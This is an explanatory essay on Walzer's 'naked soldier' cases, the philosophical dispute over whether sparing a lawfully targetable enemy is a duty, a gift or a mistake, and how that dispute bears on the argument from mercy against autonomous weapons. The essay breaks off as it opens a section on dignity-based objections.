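# Walzer's "Naked Soldiers" and the Argument from Mercy Against Autonomous Weapons

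## What did Walzer say about soldiers who would not shoot?

In the ethics of war, a "naked soldier" is a combatant whom an enemy catches unaware while he is doing something ordinary and unthreatening, such as bathing or smoking. The label comes from the American political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gathers five accounts by soldiers who had such a man in their sights and did not want to shoot him. Opponents of autonomous weapons now appeal to this kind of mercy, arguing that a machine would kill where a person might hold fire. Walzer used the five cases to test his answer to a different question, which was why soldiers may kill one another at all.

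An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An example is a drone that someone launches to search an area and that strikes whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle. The definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers by video link, however far away the pilot sits, because a person picks the target and decides to strike.

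Under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, members of the fighting forces other than medics and chaplains are combatants. They may kill enemy combatants without committing a crime, and the enemy may attack them at almost any time, including when they are asleep, eating or running away. The permission depends on membership, regardless of what the soldier is doing. The usual rationale is practical, since a soldier who is asleep tonight will fight tomorrow, and an attacker who sees his uniform can't tell what he intends to do.

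The main exception covers anyone who is hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted the same year Walzer's book came out, defines the term. It covers a person who has fallen into the enemy's power, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. It does not cover a soldier merely because he is taking a bath. A person who is covered loses the protection if he fights on or tries to escape.

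Walzer uses the term "war convention" for the norms, laws and customs by which people judge conduct in war. He opens chapter 9, on page 138, with what he calls its first principle: once a war has begun, soldiers are open to attack at any time unless they are wounded or captured. He then gives the first complaint against this principle, that it is unfair, a piece of "class legislation". On this view, few soldiers are wholehearted about fighting. Most do not think of themselves as warriors and spend most of their time doing other things, so the enemy should not be free to kill them at those times.

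### The five cases

Walzer writes that the same story appears often in war memoirs and letters from the front. He distinguishes it from the military writer S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most front-line soldiers never fired their guns, because the five men who wrote these accounts did fire at other times and could give reasons for holding back in these cases.

Walzer's first example comes from a letter the poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother on May 14, 1917. Owen's unit was marching along a sunken road, knowing that it had already passed some German outposts, when the order came to line the bank. The men fixed bayonets, opened their ammunition pouches and peered over. They saw one German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out in front, like a diver. "Nobody offered to shoot him, he looked too funny," Owen wrote. The British soon took him prisoner. Walzer allows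 that everyone may have been waiting for an order, but he takes Owen to mean that no one wanted to fire. The episode is rather weak evidence of mercy, because sparing the man required no sacrifice, and Walzer concedes that killing him would have been superfluous.

The most famous case, and the least merciful, comes from Robert Graves's autobiography, *Good-bye to All That*. Graves was sniping from a concealed loophole when he saw, through a telescopic sight, a German bathing in the third line of trenches, about seven hundred yards away. He "disliked the idea of shooting a naked man", so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, saying the sergeant was the better shot, and left. The sergeant shot the bather. Walzer hesitates to call Graves's dislike a moral feeling and suspects it was an officer's disdain for conduct unbecoming a gentleman. Even so, he thinks it rested on something morally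 important, the recognition that a naked man is not, at that moment, a soldier.

Graves's memoir gives some support to the suspicion. Walzer quotes the revised text of 1957, but in the first edition, of 1929, Graves reports even the death second-hand, writing that the sergeant "got him, he said". A few pages later in that edition, Graves is on patrol at night, twelve yards from a German lying on his back humming a waltz. His sergeant shows him a revolver and raises his eyebrows. Graves signals no, with a covering party of ten men close by. Back in his own trench, he asks the artillery to shell the party of Germans he has just seen digging. Graves evidently did not object to killing men who suspected nothing, but he would not shoot a naked man himself.

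George Orwell was sniping for the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War when a man jumped out of the opposing trench and ran along the top of the parapet in full view. The man was half-dressed and was holding up his trousers with both hands. He was presumably carrying a message to an officer, which made him a legitimate military target. Orwell did not fire. One reason, he wrote, was that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards. Where Walzer's quotation has an ellipsis, Orwell's essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War" (1942) gives another reason, which is that he was thinking chiefly about getting back to his own trench while aeroplanes had the enemy's attention. But he also held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer notices that Orwell wrote "you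 don't feel like shooting at him", which is weaker than "you should not". He also wonders what evidence Orwell had for adding that this sort of thing happens all the time in wars.

In the fourth case, mercy carried a risk. Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier at Anzio in Italy in the Second World War, described a gaudy sunrise, with birds singing, and a figure in German uniform wandering "like a sleep-walker" across the line of fire. The man had plainly forgotten the war and was enjoying the promise of spring, as Trevelyan and his companions had been moments before. A soldier named Viner asked, without expression, whether to "bump him off". Trevelyan quickly decided to have him scare the man away instead. The others laughed about it afterwards, except for one sergeant, who said they should have killed the man because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. The sergeant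 was probably right about the military risk.

Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War and later a socialist leader, wrote the account that Walzer finds the most reflective. Lussu and a corporal had crept at night into a position overlooking the Austrian trenches, which the Italians had attacked many times without success and had come to imagine as hardly human places. In the morning they watched the Austrians drink coffee. A young officer appeared, and Lussu took aim. Then the officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu found that he wanted one too. He had good cover and time to think. He believed the war was justified, he had obligations to the men under his command, and he wrote, "I knew it was my duty to fire," but he did not fire. He reasoned that leading a hundred men against another hundred was different from picking out a single man who had no idea of the danger, and that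 "to kill him like that is to murder him". Walzer drily asks what else a sniper does. Lussu asked the corporal whether he would shoot, and the corporal said no.

In *War Classics*, Spenceley (2026) reviews the book for a military history magazine and links these cases to drone operators in the war in Ukraine, asking how an operator feels on seeing a hunted soldier's last moment of terror. Spenceley also writes that snipers spared all five men, but one died, one became a prisoner, and three got away. The motives were also mixed. Only Lussu acted on anything like a principle, and he believed that he was failing in his duty by doing so.

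### Why the bather is still a target

Walzer nonetheless thinks that the refusals go "to the heart of the war convention". He explains on page 142 that to say someone has a right to life is to recognise a fellow creature who is not threatening me, who is acting peacefully, and who is worth as much as I am. An enemy who is trying to kill me has set himself apart from me and from our common humanity, but only temporarily. When he hitches up his trousers or lights a cigarette, the stereotype of the enemy breaks down, and the soldier with the rifle sees him as a fellow human being.

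Walzer grants that the case might be different if the bathing soldier were thinking only of the next battle and how many he will kill in it. He thinks this is unlikely, because the ordinary soldier wants to survive this battle and avoid the next one, and prays for a minor wound and a trip home. Walzer asks how it can be right to kill the man at rest if we suppose that he is thinking of home, as we would be.

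Walzer answers that shooting a naked soldier is still right, or at least permitted, and that most of the soldiers in the stories knew it. He says at the start, on page 138, that naked soldiers "appear to regain their right to life" but in fact do not. What the five men saw was real, and it shows what the right consists of and what a soldier gives up when he loses it, but seeing it does not restore the right.

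Sparing the man is therefore an act of kindness. Insofar as it brings some danger or slightly lowers the odds of victory, Walzer likens it on page 143 to a supererogatory act, meaning one that is morally good but beyond what duty requires. The comparison is loose, as he says himself. A typical supererogatory act, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger, involves doing more than one must, whereas a soldier who holds his fire does less than he is permitted to do. Walzer also does not explain how sparing the man could go beyond duty if, as Lussu thought, the soldier had a duty to shoot. Later writers have disputed whether such sparing is right at all.

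### The lone sentry

So far Walzer has only asserted that a soldier may still be killed while bathing. He begins his defence by arguing that the rules of war rest on individual rights, but that those rights do not determine the rules precisely. History and the pressure of military necessity also shape them. His example is a nineteenth-century attempt to turn one kind of mercy into a rule.

The war correspondent Archibald Forbes wrote that killing a sentry, alone outside his post or at the edge of his lines, "by a pot shot at long range" was simply murder, like shooting a partridge on the ground. Walzer finds the same idea in the *Lieber Code* of 1863, the instructions that the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War. He quotes Article 69, under which soldiers are not to fire on outposts, sentinels or pickets "except to drive them in", and ends the quotation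 there with an ellipsis.

Lieber's sentence goes on to make a second exception, for cases where "a positive order, special or general", has told the troops to fire. A general order could cover a whole army for a whole campaign, so a commander could remove the sentry's protection whenever he liked. Lieber protected the truly helpless even against orders. Under Article 71 of the *Lieber Code*, anyone who intentionally killed an enemy "already wholly disabled", or who ordered or encouraged soldiers to do it, faced death on conviction. Article 69 moved the decision to shoot sentries from the individual soldier to his superiors, and it never gave the sentry a right to be left alone. The full text fits Walzer's conclusion better than the part he quotes.

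Walzer then imagines that armies had extended the idea, so that a soldier was open to attack only while he was actually fighting. War would become a series of set battles, more or less announced in advance. An army could still win decisively by pursuing a beaten enemy, but sniping, ambush, constant harassment and surprise attack would be forbidden. Some wars have been fought this way. The arrangement never lasts, he argues on page 143, because it gives a systematic advantage to the larger and better-equipped army. A force that cannot win in the open depends on surprise, so accepting the limit would more or less mean agreeing to lose. The weaker side therefore refuses, pleading military necessity, and guerrilla war is the extreme form of that refusal.

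This explains why a rule protecting naked soldiers would break down, but it does not show that killing them isn't wrong, since a weak army could also plead necessity for shooting its prisoners. Walzer sees this difficulty and examines the plea of necessity on page 144. In its usual form, the plea covers whatever would make the enemy submit with the least loss of time, life and money. German writers called this doctrine *Kriegsraison*, or reason of war. Walzer says the plea is nearly always false if taken literally. An act would be necessary only if no other course improved the odds at all, and there is always some other course. People who call an act necessary are exaggerating a claim about probability and risk. A reduction in risk can justify killing only those whom we already have reason to think liable to be killed.

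### "A dangerous man"

Walzer bases liability on membership in the class of soldiers, which is set apart from peaceful life. Armies train soldiers, arm them and require them to fight on command. A particular soldier may do little fighting, and war may not be his personal enterprise, but it is the enterprise of his class. By enlisting or submitting to conscription, he has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man", even if he had few options, and so he finds himself in danger. On this account, he is still liable while taking a bath, because bathing doesn't change what he has become.

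The conscript is the obvious hard case, and the argument depends heavily on the word "allowed". Walzer replies partly in a footnote on the French historian Marc Bloch, who had argued that in a national emergency no adult can claim immunity from the common danger. Walzer instead starts from the view that everyone is immune from attack and asks how a person loses that immunity. His answer is that people lose it by bearing arms effectively, because they then endanger others. He does not make this depend on how willingly they took up arms.

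Walzer's treatment of munitions workers, on pages 145 and 146, shows how much his argument depends on whether a person belongs to the class of soldiers. He holds that an enemy may attack workers in a tank factory when military necessity calls for it, but only while they are doing the threatening work there, and not in their homes. The critics wanted the same limit for soldiers. Walzer applies it to workers, whom he considers only partly assimilated to the military, but not to soldiers, whom he considers armed and ready to fight wherever they are.

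The permission to kill enemy soldiers leaves room to choose. Armies and individual soldiers can raise or lower the risks an enemy faces, and Walzer says that military necessity has "free play" in these choices, as do "kindness and magnanimity" (p. 145). Trevelyan could let the sleepwalking German go, and his sergeant could object, because neither sparing the man nor shooting him would have violated his rights.

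## Is it right to spare an enemy whom the law allows you to kill?

If Walzer is right, an enemy whom a sniper catches in the bath has no right to be spared. Sparing him might still be the better choice, or, as Lussu feared, it might wrong someone else, such as the sniper's own comrades. Some later writers argue that sparing such a man is usually a duty, and others argue that it is a moral mistake. A third position, close to Walzer's own, falls between these two.

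### A gift to the enemy

Neil Renic's *Battlefield Mercy* (2019) defends the middle position. He defines battlefield mercy as sparing an enemy on humanitarian grounds when one has a moral and legal licence to kill him. Renic agrees with Walzer that this can be supererogatory, but he raises a problem that Walzer did not address. By doing more for the enemy than he has to, the merciful soldier may fail his own side. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, allows the death penalty for a soldier who "willfully fails to do his utmost" to engage or destroy enemy troops. British army doctrine refers to a "legal right and duty to fight and if necessary kill".

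Both texts are less strict than they appear. The American offence, under Article 99, requires that the soldier had a duty to engage the troops in question, but the article does not specify when that duty exists. The British phrase includes the qualifier "if necessary". A sniper with orders to shoot anyone who shows himself plainly has a duty to fire, but a scout who comes across a man washing may not.

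Suppose the duty does apply. Philosophers such as R. M. Hare and David Heyd hold that an act cannot be supererogatory if performing it means neglecting an obligation. Renic answers with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes upon a car crash and offers one of her kidneys to a victim. She misses the lunch, which she had a duty to attend, but her offer clearly goes beyond what morality demands.

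The example shows that a great good can outweigh a duty, but it fits the soldier badly. Kamm's donor misses lunch as a side effect of donating, whereas a soldier with orders to shoot breaks his duty by holding fire. She also gives up her own kidney, and the friend at the restaurant loses an hour, while the soldier's mercy could lead to a comrade's death.

Renic relies only partly on Kamm. He adds that the moral worth of sparing the enemy must outweigh the duty to kill him, which he thinks is possible only when the target poses no immediate physical threat. Because rules are blunt, the one that exposes all combatants to attack sometimes exposes men whose deaths achieve little. In those cases, he argues, soldiers still have a right to kill, but their obligation to do so loses its urgency. His example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when British helicopter crews circled over Iraqi tanks as a warning,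 so that the men inside could get out before the tanks were destroyed. The case is attractive but easy, because the crews gave up very little of what they had come to do.

Renic thinks three things move soldiers to mercy. One is vulnerability, which he treats as a precondition, and another is empathy. The German writer Ernst Jünger was about to kill a French soldier in the First World War when the man held out a photograph of himself with his family, "a plea from another world". But empathy can also serve cruelty, as when an interrogator uses his feel for a prisoner's mind to find the weak spots. Renic therefore adds self-reflection, a soldier's readiness to ask what killing this man would do to his own character. He takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who thought a habit of living with themselves set apart the Germans who opposed Nazism, more than moral sophistication did. Renic offers this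 part as speculation. It also has a difficulty, because a soldier can keep his own conscience clean without saving anyone, as Graves did when he passed the rifle to his sergeant.

### A duty to the enemy

The philosopher Daniel Restrepo thinks that the naked soldier is owed more than generosity. In *Excuses, justifications, and the just war tradition*, Restrepo (2017) argues that people who kill such a man have only excuses and no moral justification. A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse concedes that it was wrong but lessens the blame. A frightened conscript under orders may have a very good excuse.

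In a later article, "In Defense of Mercy" (2020), Restrepo argues that killing a naked soldier is wrong "at least in most circumstances", and that the spirit of the law already protects him even if the letter does not. His critic Zając quotes the main steps of the argument in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier* (2022). Other combatants are "fair game" because they know that an attack may come and can take cover, call for help, retreat or surrender. The naked soldier is badly placed to do any of this because he is unaware of the danger. The point about surrender is the most telling, since an enemy may not shoot a soldier who has surrendered, and the naked soldier has no chance to surrender before he is shot.

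This is hard to sustain as an account of the law. Article 41 does not protect the bather. Samuel Walker's *Lawful Murder* (2012) finds no principled limit in the law of war on killing combatants, even when a death brings no military advantage. Blum's *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010) describes a 1993 case in which Bosnian Serb forces fired mortars at Bosnian soldiers who were playing football, and also hit spectators. By Blum's account, an international tribunal convicted the commanders for the harm to civilians but found nothing unlawful in attacking the players. Blum also reports that in 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested a non-binding test of how necessary it is to kill a given combatant, but experts who took part in the study resisted it.

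The case for changing the law to require mercy is stronger than the case that it already does. Blum, a law professor at Harvard, points out that an attacker must have reason to think that a particular building or vehicle contributes to military action, but may presume that every soldier does. A tank on display at the Smithsonian is therefore not a lawful target, while a soldier working there as a guide is. Blum would keep the presumption that soldiers are dangerous but let evidence rebut it, and would require armies to capture or disable enemies when feasible. She finds Walzer's phrase about the soldier who became "a dangerous man" unconvincing when the man is clearly not dangerous at the time.

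In *War Crimes and Just War* (2007), the philosopher Larry May goes further. He grounds the rules of war in humaneness, which he connects with honour and mercy, and he separates combatants from everyone else by their ability to defend themselves. On that test the bather is not a combatant while he is undressed and unarmed, and the likelihood that he will soon become one again does not justify shooting him now. May allows a soldier in an emergency to go by uniforms alone. He expects finer judgement only from soldiers who have time for it, as a sniper watching a man bathe seven hundred yards away usually does.

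### A favour at other people's expense

Maciej Zając, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, thinks this argument confuses vulnerability with harmlessness, since a man who is helpless against one person can still be deadly to others. Restrepo (2019), in *Naked Soldiers, Naked Terrorists, and the Justifiability of Drone Warfare*, had extended his argument to people whom drones kill without warning. Zając answers that Taliban fighters could do nothing about the drones overhead but were killing and terrorising the local population during the same period. He adds that every soldier who dies in an attack is helpless at the moment he dies. He also thinks a soldier's ignorance of the danger makes no moral difference, because either the soldier has blundered, and armies exploit every other kind of blunder, or his enemy has worked hard to surprise him. As an example of such effort, Zając asks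 whether Hannibal, who lost an eye crossing the Arno marshes, should then have announced himself to the Romans.

Zając also denies that a soldier at rest has stopped taking part in the war. Nobody can fight for months without sleeping, eating and washing, so these are part of fighting, just as stopping at red lights is part of driving across town. From a military point of view, a soldier who washes is maintaining an asset, as he is when he cleans his rifle. Zając overstates this when he writes that the man "definitely will be a threat within an hour", because the man's unit may rotate out of the line or the war may end. But he needs only the weaker claim that a soldier is a reliably recurring threat, which is true of most soldiers in most wars.

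Suppose that a bath takes thirty minutes, and that a man is immune because he is thirty minutes from fighting. Then reserves and troops moving up to the front are immune too, and so are the staff officers planning next month's offensive, who are much further from harming anyone. Zając calls this doctrine "War Presentism" and doesn't accuse Restrepo of holding it, since Restrepo accepts that an enemy may attack troops on the march. But if distance in time doesn't protect those troops, it is hard to see how it protects the bather.

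Restrepo could reply that the man is idle, unaware and exposed all at once, and that the combination matters. Zając's example of a sniper shows how hard such a rule would be to apply. The sniper sees two men in a trench, one showering and one cleaning a rifle. The second man puts the rifle down and lights a cigarette, then looks out over no man's land as he smokes, which makes him an observer. He would gain and lose immunity within a minute. A prisoner's status is far more stable, and it requires him to be out of the war, whereas the man in the shower would be protected without leaving it. Blum admits to similar trouble with her own proposal, and calls a test based on time "trickier" than one based on a soldier's role.

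Most of this does not count against Renic's argument. He agrees that the bather is liable to attack and proposes no new protected class, so he does not need to distinguish the man in the shower from the man with the rifle. Mercy can be arbitrary in the way a gift can, since someone who gives money to one beggar does not wrong the next. The claim that rest is part of fighting does weaken his position somewhat. He says that the duty to kill loses its urgency when the target poses no immediate threat, but if the target will be a threat again in the morning, there is still a reason to shoot him tonight.

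The most serious objection to Renic is that mercy can put other people at risk. A spared enemy may go on to kill not only the merciful soldier but also the soldier's comrades or the civilians they are protecting. Zając grants that mercy would be supererogatory if the soldier bore the added risk alone, but he considers it impermissible to transfer that risk to others, "especially without their consent". Renic mentions that the later danger must be weighed, but he does not say how heavily.

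Suppose that an enemy army of 100,000 will kill 20,000 of our soldiers before the war ends. Each enemy soldier then accounts on average for a fifth of a death, so a sniper who spares one at random prevents one nearly certain death but adds a fifth of an expected death on our side. This rough calculation leaves out civilian deaths and the chance of losing the war, and sparing an officer would do more harm than sparing a cook. Still, if an enemy's life counted for as much as a comrade's, sparing him would often be the better choice. Zając's conclusion therefore depends on giving the enemy's life less weight. He argues that an unjust aggressor has no claim to have his interests weighed at all, and that even a small gain in the defenders' safety justifies killing him.

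That would show that a soldier may shoot, but not that he must. For the stronger conclusion, Zając must also assume that comrades can demand every available reduction in risk, however slight. Armies do not accept that premise, since they grant leave and stop to bury their dead even though both leave fewer men on the front line. A shot can also give away the shooter's position, in which case holding fire is safer for everyone on his side.

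It also matters whether the people put at risk consent. Lussu's corporal agreed with him, though the two of them could hardly speak for the rest of the Italian army. Trevelyan's sergeant, who was one of the people at risk, objected. A commander can settle the matter in advance through rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may fire. Renic's claim still holds in a narrower form. Sparing an enemy is a gift when the added risk to others is slight or they accept it, but when the risk is serious and they have not accepted it, the soldier is being generous with other people's safety.

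### Cause, conscription and capture

Walzer treats soldiers on both sides as moral equals. Revisionist philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre disagree, holding that, in general, only those fighting for a just cause may kill. If they are right, the moral character of sparing an enemy depends on which side the soldier is fighting for. As Renic notes, a soldier in an unjust war who spares a just opponent is only refraining from a killing he had no right to commit. A just soldier who spares an aggressor is giving him something, and Zając's worry about comrades and civilians applies fully in this case.

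Three of Walzer's five cases come from the First World War. Zając concedes that in a war where both sides are in the wrong, killing naked soldiers would be wrong, as would all the other killing. Mercy is harder to defend at Anzio, because Trevelyan was fighting Nazi Germany. But soldiers rarely see their own cause as a historian would, and nearly all of them believe it is just. A soldier who has serious doubts has an additional reason to hold his fire, because if his cause is unjust, it is wrong for him to kill.

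Conscription makes less difference than one might expect. Zając compares the idle soldier to one of five men who stand silently behind a robber as he asks for a wallet. The victim must reckon with all of them, whatever they privately think. The comparison suits volunteers better than conscripts, who face punishment if they walk away. But Zając distinguishes deserving to die from being liable to attack, and he claims only that the naked soldier is liable. Blum wants more protection for soldiers but also declines to treat conscripts differently, because they may be just as threatening. A man whom the state forced into uniform deserves more pity than a volunteer. This gives his enemy a reason to spare him but not a duty, and the comrades who would bear the risk may also be conscripts.

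Capture matters most because it removes both the present threat and the future one. Zając thinks it uncontroversial that soldiers should capture an enemy who is wholly in their power when they can do so without undue risk. The law is more permissive. By Blum's account, it doesn't require soldiers to offer an enemy the chance to surrender or to try to take him alive. Zając says that the soldiers in Walzer's examples could kill the enemy but not capture him. He overlooks Owen's running German, whom the British took prisoner without harm to anyone. In the other four cases the man was out of reach, and sparing him meant leaving him free to fight.

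If sparing such soldiers is a duty, as Restrepo and May believe, then an army wrongs the people it kills when it fights in a way that rules out sparing them. If it is a kindness that soldiers don't owe, the people killed have no complaint, but the war has still lost something good, and the army has to weigh that loss against whatever it gains. If Zając is right, ruling out such mercy is an improvement, because comrades and civilians no longer suffer for a soldier's kindness to the enemy.

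## Why is mercy used against autonomous weapons, and could a machine spare anyone?

Opponents of autonomous weapons take the view that an army which can no longer spare such soldiers has lost something worth keeping. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom they may kill.
2. Sparing them has moral value.
3. A machine that attacks every lawful target it finds never spares anyone.
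4. So an army that replaces soldiers with such machines loses something of moral value.

This is far from enough to justify a ban, because armies give up valuable things for the sake of other things, and step 4 leaves open how much the loss matters. Justifying a ban requires the further premise that the loss outweighs whatever good the machines would do and that no milder rule would prevent it. Someone who thinks, as Zając does, that sparing the bather is usually a mistake will reject premise 2. Those who accept premise 2 can still disagree about what a machine would do and about whether the loss justifies a ban.

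### Who makes the argument

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, made the best-known version of the argument from mercy in a 2013 UN report. In paragraph 97, he warned against judging machines by the minimum standards that people set for soldiers. Soldiers have "a capacity for depravity", he wrote, but they can also show "some measure of grace and compassion". A machine built never to fall below the minimum might be unable to rise above it, and fielding an army of such machines would risk "giving up on hope for a better world". The paragraph does not mention Walzer.

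Heyns asked states for national moratoria, rather than a ban, while a panel of experts studied the weapons. The objection he called "overriding", in paragraphs 92 to 94, was separate from the argument from mercy. He asked whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, even if it saves lives overall, because a human being ought to make that decision and bear the weight of each death.

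Bonnie Docherty and her colleagues at Human Rights Watch wanted a ban, which they called "a moral and legal imperative" in the subtitle of their 2018 report, *Heed the Call*. Docherty holds that anyone who takes a life must first "truly understand the value of a human life" (quoted in Zając 2020, *No Right To Mercy*). A soldier could meet this requirement and still shoot an enemy soldier in the bath. It bears on mercy only indirectly, because someone who grasps what a death means may be more likely to hold his fire.

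According to Zając, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus worries in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that killing becomes inevitable, because a machine always attacks once it has identified a legitimate target, whereas a soldier with the same man in his sights can still decide not to shoot. The concern extends beyond mercy, since soldiers can also refuse an order that is lawful but immoral, or refuse to fight in a war they think unjust.

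Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, makes the direct link to Walzer. In chapter 17 of his 2018 book *Army of None*, he names Walzer, describes the naked soldiers and quotes the passage about refusals to shoot that go to the heart of the war convention. With an autonomous weapon, he writes, there would be "no human heart to stay the trigger finger", and soldiers whom a person might have spared would die. His quotation stops at Walzer's question about what it means to have a right to life and omits the answer, which is that the bathing soldier does not get the right back. A reader could therefore easily take Walzer to be condemning the shot.

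Scharre also gives the other side. When he raised the point about mercy with an army colonel at West Point, the colonel told him a story from Baghdad. The colonel's soldiers had run into a much smaller band of insurgents in the street. The insurgents threw down their weapons and ran, and the Americans did not fire. The colonel was furious because the insurgents had not surrendered and would return to fight again, and he said an autonomous weapon would have fired.

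The colonel and the opponents of autonomous weapons therefore disagree only about whether to welcome what the machine would do. They make the same prediction about its behavior, and that prediction is the weakest part of the argument.

### The girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004 Scharre's sniper team was on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan, looking for routes that Taliban fighters used, when a farmer noticed them. Soon a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, often glancing at them. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it was a radio. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The team won the firefight, but a hostile crowd was gathering below and the soldiers had to call for a force to get them out.

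When they later discussed what they would do differently, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks that shooting her would have been legal, because the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting for one side. He also thinks it would have been wrong. He says that a machine "programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants" would have attacked her.

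The law of war forbids attacks on some people and permits attacks on others, but it does not order anyone to attack a lawful target. Nor does it give machines duties of their own. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a 2025 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), insists that the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. A machine that fires at everyone the law leaves unprotected does so because people built it or set it that way, and they could have chosen a narrower setting.

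Some weapons already attack only a narrow class of targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which Scharre counts as fully autonomous, searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys any it finds without human approval. It would fly over both the girl and Graves's bather without attacking, because its designers built it to look for radars.

Other weapons fit premise 3 exactly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A soldier smoking a cigarette in that field would have had no chance of being spared.

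The girl also differs from Walzer's soldiers. She was helping the enemy at that moment, and her age was what protected her. If Scharre is right that killing her would have been wrong, then letting her go was a duty rather than an act of mercy. Her case shows that the law permits some killings that morality forbids, which is a good reason to give machines stricter orders than the law requires. But it does little to show whether a machine should spare a grown man whom a soldier may rightly shoot.

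### Programming restraint

The rules of engagement are the obvious place for stricter orders. Zając argues that a machine fit for lawful use would have to be able to follow different rules in different places, or an army would need several types of machine, each with its own rules built in. Where child soldiers are likely, commanders could order the machines to capture combatants or use non-lethal weapons. He points out that children may be among the easier people for a machine to recognise, since a combatant below a certain height is very probably a child. If the rules were inadequate for a case like Scharre's, soldiers working alongside the machine should be able to switch off its autonomous mode.

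Programmed restraint has advantages over human restraint. The machine follows the rule every time, even after its unit has suffered heavy losses. Because a commander sets the rule, programmed restraint also answers the objection that a merciful soldier risks his comrades' lives.

But any rule for sparing people has to describe a type of person or situation. The ICRC (2026) notes that "generalized target profiles" trigger an autonomous weapon's strikes, so its user does not know in advance exactly whom it will hit. An exception to a profile is just as general. A programmer might think of children, and perhaps of men asleep, but probably not of a man running along a parapet while holding up his trousers. Orwell had no rule for such a man either, but the unexpected sight changed what he wanted to do.

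A machine may also fail to recognize a soldier it could spare. Heyns doubted in 2013 that robots could tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering, both of which the law already requires an attacker to respect. Telling that a man has forgotten the war for a minute is harder still. AI has improved enormously since then, and a current model might notice that a soldier is holding up his trousers, but it might not hold fire for that reason. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that puts AI models in the position of Walzer's five soldiers. A useful test would describe targets whom the law allows the model to attack, vary what they are doing and the risks of sparing them, and record which ones the model spares.

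A fixed rule also invites cheating. If enemy soldiers learn that the machines spare men who are washing, they have a reason to pretend to wash. The law would not stop them. It forbids perfidy, which involves faking a status that the law protects, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill someone who then trusts you. Bathing has no such status, so pretending to bathe is a lawful ruse. Worse, an enemy who learns that the machines never fire at small people may be tempted to send out more children with radios. Commanders could keep the rule secret or change it often, though an enemy who watches enough attacks will probably work it out. Human mercy is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it, and no soldier would have run half-dressed along that parapet expecting George Orwell to spare him.

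Capture would avoid much of this problem, because a prisoner is no longer a threat whether or not he was pretending. Zając thinks machines could take prisoners more often than soldiers do. A machine has no moral worth of its own and need not protect itself, so an army can send it in close where it would not send a person. Similarly, Heyns wrote in paragraph 69 of his report that a frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save himself, whereas a robot can approach and fire only if the stranger shoots first.

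This is a fair point about a hypothetical machine, but the drones at Bakhmut slammed into the field, and a weapon that destroys itself in the attack cannot take prisoners. A ground robot might take a prisoner at a checkpoint or in a house, but Graves's bather was well behind the German front line, where the practical choice is still between killing a man and leaving him alone.

### Sparing without compassion

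A machine ordered not to fire at children would spare a girl without feeling anything for her. Whether that is mercy depends partly on the definition. Renic's definition requires a humanitarian motive, which rules out a machine. Zając's definition in *No Right To Mercy* requires only a decision to spare a combatant who is liable to be attacked, and a machine can perhaps make that decision.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in a 2015 article that AI cannot act for reasons, and so cannot act for the right reasons. To show why the motive might matter, they compare the machine to a sociopath. Most people, they say, would object to sending a known sociopath into combat, even if he were certain to obey every rule of war. Their argument is about killing, and they think other considerations can outweigh it. But it extends naturally to sparing, because if the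 sociopath's obedience is morally lacking without the right motive, his restraint is too.

Zając replies that we object to the sociopath because in real life nobody could be certain he would behave. He also separates the good an act does from the credit the agent deserves and from what the act reveals about the agent's character. This distinction works well for mercy, because a soldier spared by a machine goes home to his family just as he would if a person had spared him, and the motive probably matters little to him. Walzer's soldiers also had mixed motives for sparing the enemy.

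The compassion may also come from the people who direct the machine. Zając suggests that a simple machine could serve as a "transmission belt" for its programmers' intentions. A commander who pities child soldiers and orders machines to spare them is merciful in the same way as one who gives that order to troops.

No commander can pass on to a machine the change of mind Lussu had when the Austrian officer lit his cigarette, because whoever writes the rule months earlier has not seen the officer. Whether a programmed rule can replace mercy therefore depends on why mercy is valuable in premise 2. If it is valuable because it saves lives, a rule can replace it and might even save more of them. But if its value lies in one person recognising another as a fellow human being, that value is lost however many people the machine spares.

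### "No Right to Mercy"

Zając examines objections to autonomous weapons that appeal to human dignity, by which he means the inherent worth of every person. He assumes that the weapons obey the law of war, since if they could not, that alone would be reason enough to reject them. He then asks what wrong they would still do to the enemy soldiers they kill.

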